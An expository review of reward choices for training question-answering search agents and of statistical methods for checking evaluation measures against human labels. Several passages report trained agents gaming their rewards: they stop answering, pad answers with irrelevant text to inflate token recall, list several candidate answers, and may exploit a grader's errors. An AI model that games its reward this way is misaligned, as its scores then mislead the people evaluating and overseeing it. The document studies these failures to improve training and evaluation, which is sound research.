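Jayadas and colleagues compared three versions of training that differed only in the reward. The first used exact match and the second used F1. The third also used F1 but gave 0.1 instead of 0 to a wrong answer in the proper format, so that a wrong answer earned more than no answer. They ran each version three times with different random seeds, which change the order of the questions and the model's sampled attempts.

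The training questions came from MuSiQue, a test whose questions need two to four linked facts. The researchers then tested the agents on 51,713 questions from seven tests, including Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Before training, the model's average exact match was 0.092. The table gives the best average in each run's first 180 training steps:

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
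|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a 0.1 minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

Training on exact match gave the lowest exact match score with every seed. It also gave the lowest average F1 (0.340, against 0.393 for the plain F1 reward) and the lowest substring match (0.300 against 0.370). The best run, which used plain F1 with seed 44 and continued to step 310, reached an exact match score of 0.352.

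If the reward made no difference, exact match would have a 3.7% chance of coming last with all three seeds, and there would be an 11% chance of any of the rewards coming last every time. The gaps between exact match and plain F1 were 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, and only the last is clearly larger than the noise. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) using the test questions, which inflates every figure, perhaps by different amounts.

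More training could also change the ranking. With seed 44, the exact match run recovered from 0.249 to 0.318 by the end, slightly ahead of the version with the 0.1 minimum. An all-or-nothing reward may be slow to start because the model has to produce some exact matches before it can learn from them.

The trained agents differed most in how often they finished. On the four tests that need several facts, the agent trained on exact match failed to complete 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the most successful number of searches, the exact match agent had the highest score (0.386). This comparison is rough because the agents finished different sets of questions, but it suggests that the exact match agent lost points mainly by failing to answer.

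Jayadas and colleagues suspect that groups in which every reward was zero weakened the training signal. The exact match runs made smaller adjustments to the model, which is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not record how often all five rewards in a group were equal. They also cite an earlier comparison, with one run per reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which F1 beat exact match.

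### When a model stops answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA for 600 steps. The training method was PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing a group of attempts. The researchers tested the agents on the same seven tests as in the previous study:

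| Model and reward | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| 7B, exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| 7B, F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 |
| 3B, F1 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| 3B, exact match | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| 3B, F1 with penalties | 0.321 | 0.400 |

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the models trained on plain F1 scored lowest even on F1. Their scores sometimes fell sharply during training, as did the share of questions they answered, while their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They then subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model gave no answer and another 0.1 if it did not search, which stopped the sharp falls and raised both scores.

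Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both scoring 0, which lets the model avoid difficult reasoning without penalty. This explains why the reward did not correct the behaviour, but not why the behaviour began. Guesses are sometimes right, so guessing still scores higher on average than not answering. Exact match also gives 0 in both cases, yet the exact match runs did not collapse, and neither did the plain F1 runs of the 0.8-billion-parameter agent. The two studies used different models, training methods and questions, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

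The paper reports no repeat runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the study of the smaller agent, changing only the seed moved the score by 3 to 5 points. The 3.1-point gap between plain F1 and exact match at 7B could therefore be partly due to chance, and the 0.7-point lead of F1 with penalties over exact match could be entirely due to chance.

That last comparison also gives F1 an advantage, because Xu and colleagues did not try exact match with the same penalties. With REINFORCE, a simpler training method, F1 with penalties led plain exact match by 1.7 points at 7B and 0.3 points at 3B. (These gaps use the simple average over the seven tests. For the 7B exact match run, the paper prints 0.437, which averages two group averages. The simple average is 0.425.)

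The two studies reached opposite rankings, but in both, the agent with the worst reward often failed to answer, and the agents answered more reliably when a wrong answer earned more than no answer. That difference in reward may matter as much as the choice between exact match and F1. With seed 42, the 0.1 minimum raised the small agent's rate of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2%, although exact match rose by only 0.9 points.

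Wan and colleagues found almost no benefit from a similar bonus for well-formed wrong answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model already followed instructions, and its main reward came from a model grader, so it may have had less trouble finishing its answers.

### Long answers and lists

A reward can also make answers longer. Sun and colleagues report that in preliminary runs with an exact match reward, their model wrote very long answers, which increased the chance of including the right one, so they switched to F1.

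This is puzzling, because strict exact match gives 0 to any answer with extra words. The paper uses the strict definition for testing, but gives no separate definition for the training reward and no figures for the preliminary runs. Substring match in the training code would explain the behaviour, because it accepts a long answer that contains the reference. The paper does not confirm this, so its report is weak evidence against strict exact match. Xu and colleagues saw the reverse early in training, when answers were about 18% longer with F1 than with exact match.

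The evidence on token recall is clearer. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, tried it as a reward for a 7-billion-parameter agent. The agent added large amounts of irrelevant text to its answers, which raised its recall but lowered its score from a model grader. The researchers then added a penalty for length:

reward = token recall − 0.2 × log<sub>2</sub>(answer length ÷ (8 × reference length))

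The logarithm counts as 0 if it is negative and as 4 if it is larger than 4. Answers became much shorter, but the agent learned to list several possible answers within the limit.

The formula allows this. Suppose the reference answer is "Sweden" and length means the number of words. An answer can name eight countries without any penalty. A 16-word list that includes Sweden earns 0.8. The penalty stops growing at 128 words, so a 1,000-word answer that mentions Sweden earns 0.2, while the wrong answer "Norway" earns 0.

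F1 penalises every extra word, but it can still reward a list. Suppose a model gives Sweden a 40% chance of being right, Norway 30% and Denmark 20%. The table shows the average reward it can expect:

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Token recall or substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sweden, Norway | 0 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Sweden, Norway, Denmark | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

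Exact match rewards giving only the most likely answer, in its most usual form. Token recall and substring match reward naming every candidate. For one-word answers, F1 rewards adding a second candidate if it is more than half as likely as the first. The slightly longer answers under F1 are consistent with this hedging, but they could also come from harmless detail, such as a full name in place of a surname.

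### Training with a model grader

A grader can reject lists and accept a correct answer that is worded differently. Wu and colleagues replaced token recall as the training reward with a score of 0 or 1 from Qwen2.5-72B. The resulting agent beat the one trained on plain recall by 34.71 points and the one trained with the length penalty by 19.48. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, apparently the same one, also judged the results. The agent may have learned what that grader tends to accept, so these gaps are probably larger than the real improvement.

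Wan and colleagues compared F1 with a grader more carefully. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each reward, using live web searches. The grader during training was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers to 1,176 test questions. The models trained with the grader did much better than those trained with F1.

Their examples show what the model would have learned with F1 as the reward. F1 was 0.67 for the wrong date "June 3, 1943" (reference "2 June 1943") and 0 for "56,000" (reference "56000"). SQuAD's script deletes commas and would accept "56,000", so their code must have handled punctuation differently. A model trained on that reward would be penalised for writing numbers with the usual commas.

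The two Gemini models agreed on 97.6% of the test answers, but models from one family can make the same grading errors, and training could exploit them. When Wan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano for the reward instead, the results were about the same, so the improvement is less likely to have come from exploiting errors specific to Google's graders.

The final agent answered 71.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for the original agent trained on F1. The new reward accounts for only part of that increase, because the training method, the questions and the handling of errors during testing also changed.

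### Judging the trained model with another score

A rising reward doesn't always mean more right answers. In the small-agent study, all three versions began training with almost the same share of exact matches, but their average rewards were 0.045 for exact match, 0.072 for F1 and 0.113 for F1 with the minimum. Later, with seed 44, the version with the minimum had the highest peak reward (0.358) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches (20.5%). The differences in exact matches were small, but the rewards didn't reflect them.

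A second score can reveal what a model learned to exploit in its training score, if the two scores have different weaknesses. If an agent trained on token recall learned to give long lists, exact match or average answer length would expose this, but substring match would not, because it also rewards long lists. Sun and colleagues trained all their agents on F1 and tested them with strict exact match, which gives no credit for a list of candidates or a date that is wrong by one day.

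For an agent trained with a grader, a grader from another company is a better check than the same one, and people should also read some of the answers. *MASKSEARCH* reports its final results in token recall, which at least differs from the training reward, but an agent had previously inflated token recall by adding irrelevant text.

An average score can also hide that an agent avoids answering questions. An agent that answers every question and gets 40% right has the same exact match as one that answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right. Xu and colleagues could tell avoiding questions apart from answering them wrongly only because they tracked the share of questions answered separately from the accuracy of the answers.

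## Checking a measure on labelled answers and reporting the result

Published comparisons show that a measure can match human judgement on one system's answers but not on another's. An evaluator therefore has to test the measure on answers from the systems being compared. A few hundred hand-labelled answers are usually enough to reveal a serious fault and show whether it hurts one system's score more than another's.

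### Labelling the answers

The evaluator draws answers at random from every system and makes sure the sample includes each answer type, such as names, dates, calculated numbers and lists. Labellers see the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the measure's score or the system's name. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, used this design. Four experts labelled 100 runs without knowing which model produced each run, how it scored or what the automated grader decided.

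Half of those runs were failures and half were successes, so that both would appear. Balancing a sample this way can distort error rates. Suppose a measure accepts 604 of a system's 1,000 answers (600 right, 4 wrong) and rejects 396 (200 right, 196 wrong). It accepts 75% of the right answers. In a sample of 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers, it will appear to accept only about 66% of the right ones. Counting each accepted answer 6.04 times and each rejected answer 3.96 times restores the true proportions.

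Labellers need written rules. Li and colleagues gave theirs the seven quiz rules behind PEDANTS. Under these rules, an answer may be less detailed than the reference if it includes what the question requires. For example, "Europe" is wrong if the reference answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower is "France". An answer may also add details that don't contradict the reference, and a correct answer counts as correct even if it is missing from the stored list. On 6,626 answers with two labels each, the labellers' agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

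Two people should label every answer independently, and the evaluator should calculate their agreement before they discuss the labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models that agree with users too readily, reports agreement between labels that the annotators finalised after discussion, and acknowledges that such figures don't measure independent agreement.

The percentage of matching labels looks high when most answers fall into one category. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

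kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test of questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgements. Their kappa was 0.82, which implies about 69% agreement by chance alone.

Low agreement between people usually means the rules need work. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, reports a kappa of 0.54 between two experts on one kind of label and 0.52 between the grader and an expert. A better grader won't help much when experts draw the distinction differently. Still, a grader can agree with the experts' majority vote more than the experts agree with each other. On the hardest label in *The Collaboration Tax*, agreement was 0.40 among the experts but 0.71 between the grader and their majority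 vote, probably because voting cancels out some individual errors.

A third person can settle the remaining disagreements. Labellers should also flag reference answers that look wrong, because unflagged mistakes in the references make the measure's errors hard to interpret. *ListQA* checked 481 of its reference answers against the source tables and found errors in 8, or 1.7% (95% interval 0.8% to 3.2%).

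If the evaluator uses the labels to improve a grading prompt or choose a cut-off for F1, the final error rates have to come from a separate set of labelled answers. Otherwise the measure will look more accurate than it is.

### From error rates to a corrected score

For a yes-or-no measure, the earlier formula for a biased score needs only two error rates, which the labels supply for each system. Let s be the share of right answers that the measure accepts, and t the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If p is the system's true accuracy, its reported score A is:

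A = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

The labels in *From Preference Data to Personalization* illustrate the formula. People found inappropriate agreement in 131 of 299 responses, or 43.8%. The grader flagged all 131, but also 24 of the other 168, so s was 1 and t was 0.857. The formula gives 0.438 + 0.143 × 0.562 = 0.518, which matches the grader's rate of 51.8%. The grader matched the human labels on 92% of the responses but still overstated the rate by 8 points.

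This made-up example of a reversed ranking has 1,000 answers from each system:

| | Terse system | Wordy system |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (p) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Right answers accepted (s) | 0.95 (665 of 700) | 0.75 (600 of 800) |
| Wrong answers rejected (t) | 0.98 (294 of 300) | 0.98 (196 of 200) |
| Reported score (A) | 0.671 | 0.604 |

The wordy system is 10 points better but scores 6.7 points lower, because the measure rejects a quarter of its right answers.

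Solving the formula for p corrects the score:

p = (A + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

This correction gives 0.584 ÷ 0.73 = 0.80 for the wordy system and 0.651 ÷ 0.93 = 0.70 for the terse one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction needs a yes-or-no score because s and t are rates of acceptance and rejection. Token F1 would therefore need a cut-off first. The correction also fails when s + t is close to 1. The measure then accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so its score hardly depends on accuracy, and the correction divides by s + t − 1, which is close to 0. If s is 0.55 and t is 0.50, an error of 1 point in A moves the corrected accuracy by 20 points. For InstructGPT without sample answers in its prompt, s was 0.18 under exact match, so the correction would multiply an error in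 A by more than five even if t were 1.

Each system needs its own s and t. If the evaluator applied the average s of 0.85 to both systems in the table, the corrected scores would be 0.78 for the terse system and 0.70 for the wordy one. The terse system would still wrongly rank higher, and the gap would grow to 8.1 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But when Mistral Large graded the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

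This happened because s + t − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. When a grader is this poor, finding a better one is more useful than correcting its scores.

### How many labels are enough

Accuracy estimated from human labels has sampling error too. If people judge 200 randomly chosen answers and find 80% right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, either way.

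A corrected score combines this kind of error with the error in the automatic score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes both. Let n be the number of automatically scored answers, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of right and wrong answers in a separate labelled sample. The standard error of the corrected accuracy is:

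√[ A(1 − A) ÷ n + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁ + (1 − p)² × t(1 − t) ÷ m₀ ] ÷ (s + t − 1)

The 95% interval again extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of its centre. Lee and colleagues make it reliable for small samples by shifting the centre slightly and adding one success and one failure to the counts behind s and t, and about two of each to the count behind A. They simulated a grader with s = 0.9 and t = 0.7, using 1,000 scored and 200 labelled answers. Over 10,000 repetitions, the interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of p.

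*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with a simpler one called prediction-powered inference. For each labelled answer, the evaluator subtracts the human label, 1 or 0, from the measure's score. The evaluator then averages these differences and subtracts the average from A to get the corrected score. For the wordy system, the average difference is 0.604 − 0.80 = −0.196, so the corrected score is again 0.80. This method also works for token F1, because it doesn't use s or t. A tuned version gives the automatic scores less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

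Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the simpler method has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction. But it assumes that the labelled answers are typical of the rest. If an evaluator reuses old labels from an easier set of questions, where more answers were right, the simpler method becomes biased, while the error-rate correction stays valid as long as s and t haven't changed.

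The table applies the published large-sample formulas to the two made-up systems, with 200 randomly chosen labelled answers and 1,000 other answers per system. Each figure is the distance in points from the estimate to either end of its 95% interval:

| Method | Terse system | Wordy system |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Error-rate correction | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| Average difference | 4.0 | 6.4 |
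| Average difference, tuned | 3.6 | 4.6 |

For the wordy system, the error-rate correction gives a less precise estimate than the 200 human labels alone, because the measure rejects too many of the system's right answers to add much information.

Lee and colleagues work out when the error-rate correction improves on human labels alone. If s and t are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even with unlimited automatic scores. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough. Deciding whether a short answer matches a reference is easier, so graders should meet the condition more often there.

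### Comparing systems on the same questions

An evaluator can detect smaller differences by giving every system the same questions and comparing the systems question by question. Suppose people judge both systems' answers to 200 questions:

| | Wordy system right | Wordy system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Terse system right | 130 | 10 |
| Terse system wrong | 30 | 30 |

The wordy system answers 160 questions correctly and the terse one 140, a difference of 10 points. The 95% interval for this difference is ±6.0 points. It would be ±8.4 points if the systems had answered different questions. Using the same questions narrows the interval because a hard question lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged.

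McNemar's test uses only the 40 questions on which exactly one system was right. If the systems were equally good, each should be right on about 20 of them, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) applies this test to Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. In one German condition, the interval for the difference was about 25 points either way, so pairing doesn't make up for a very small sample.

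Repeating each question also helps, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. For two typical models that solve about half the problems, a difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

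Repeated runs reduce the noise in the answers but don't show how the scores would change with a different set of questions, so an error bar based only on variation between runs is incomplete. Handa and Azad ran every question five times, then calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the questions, keeping the two conditions paired.

In this resampling, the evaluator should draw whole reports or conversations rather than single questions, because several FinQA questions can come from one report and an early error in a ConvFinQA conversation can cause errors in later answers. Treating related questions as independent usually makes the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

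Comparing many systems makes false positives more likely. Six systems form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, at least one pair would show a "significant" difference at the 5% level about half the time. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that a ranking needs both pairing and an adjustment for multiple comparisons.

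### What to report

Another team can reproduce a score only if it knows every choice that affects it. The published account should state:

- the full prompt, including any sample questions, and the model's version, provider and settings, such as the limit on output length
- the rule for extracting the final answer, and how often it found nothing
- the normalisation script and its version
- the version of the test, the number of reference answers per question, and any corrections to them
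- for numbers, the size of the tolerance, whether it is absolute or relative, and the treatment of units, percentages, signs and rounding
- for programs, whether matching means identical text or mathematical equivalence, and how the scorer treats constants
- for a model grader, its exact version, settings and prompt, and its s and t for each system with the number of labels behind them
- the number of failed runs and what happened to them

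Evaluators should treat failed runs differently depending on the cause. If the model refuses, runs out of space or never commits to an answer, the run should score 0 because the user gets nothing. Handa and Azad gave a 0 to conversations with no attempted answer. If the provider's server times out, the evaluator should run the question again, because the failure is unlikely to reflect the model's ability.

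Governments have begun to publish guidance on keeping evaluation records. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping the complete model and grader logs and the exact version of the code. It also recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs, which can reveal formatting errors that are not visible in an average score. Another team can use stored outputs to apply a different tolerance or grader without running the model again.

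A report should state what each interval covers. If only the tested questions matter, as with a company's fixed list of queries, the uncertainty comes from scoring errors and variation in the model's answers. An interval for financial questions in general must also account for the choice of questions, which makes it wider. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists confusion between different notions of performance as a common fault in benchmark reports.

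A results table is most informative with a strict and a lenient score side by side. This one adds a third made-up system, which tends to list several possible answers. All figures are percentages, and the human labels cover 200 answers per system:

| System | Exact match | Model grader | Human labels | No answer extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 67.1 | 70.9 | 70 ± 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Wordy | 60.4 | 79.6 | 80 ± 5.5 | 6.2 |
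| Listing | 40.0 | 68.0 | 50 ± 6.9 | 0.9 |

The terse system's two scores are close, so the choice of measure hardly matters for it. The wordy system's scores differ by 19 points, and the human labels support the grader, so exact match is marking right answers wrong because of their form. Better extraction could recover at most 6.2 of those points. The rest must come from differences in wording or extra text.

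The listing system has an even larger gap, but people put its accuracy 18 points below the grader's score and 10 points above exact match. The grader accepts many lists that contain the right answer among wrong ones, and a stricter grading prompt might fix that.

A large gap between the scores therefore shows that the measures score many answers differently, but not which measure is wrong. The true accuracy lies between the two scores only if the strict measure wrongly rejects at least as many answers as it wrongly accepts, and the lenient measure wrongly accepts at least as many as it wrongly rejects. The bounds from program accuracy and execution accuracy assume a stronger version of this condition. If the evaluator can label only a few answers, the most useful ones to label are those that the two measures score differently. These are roughly one in five of the wordy system's answers.
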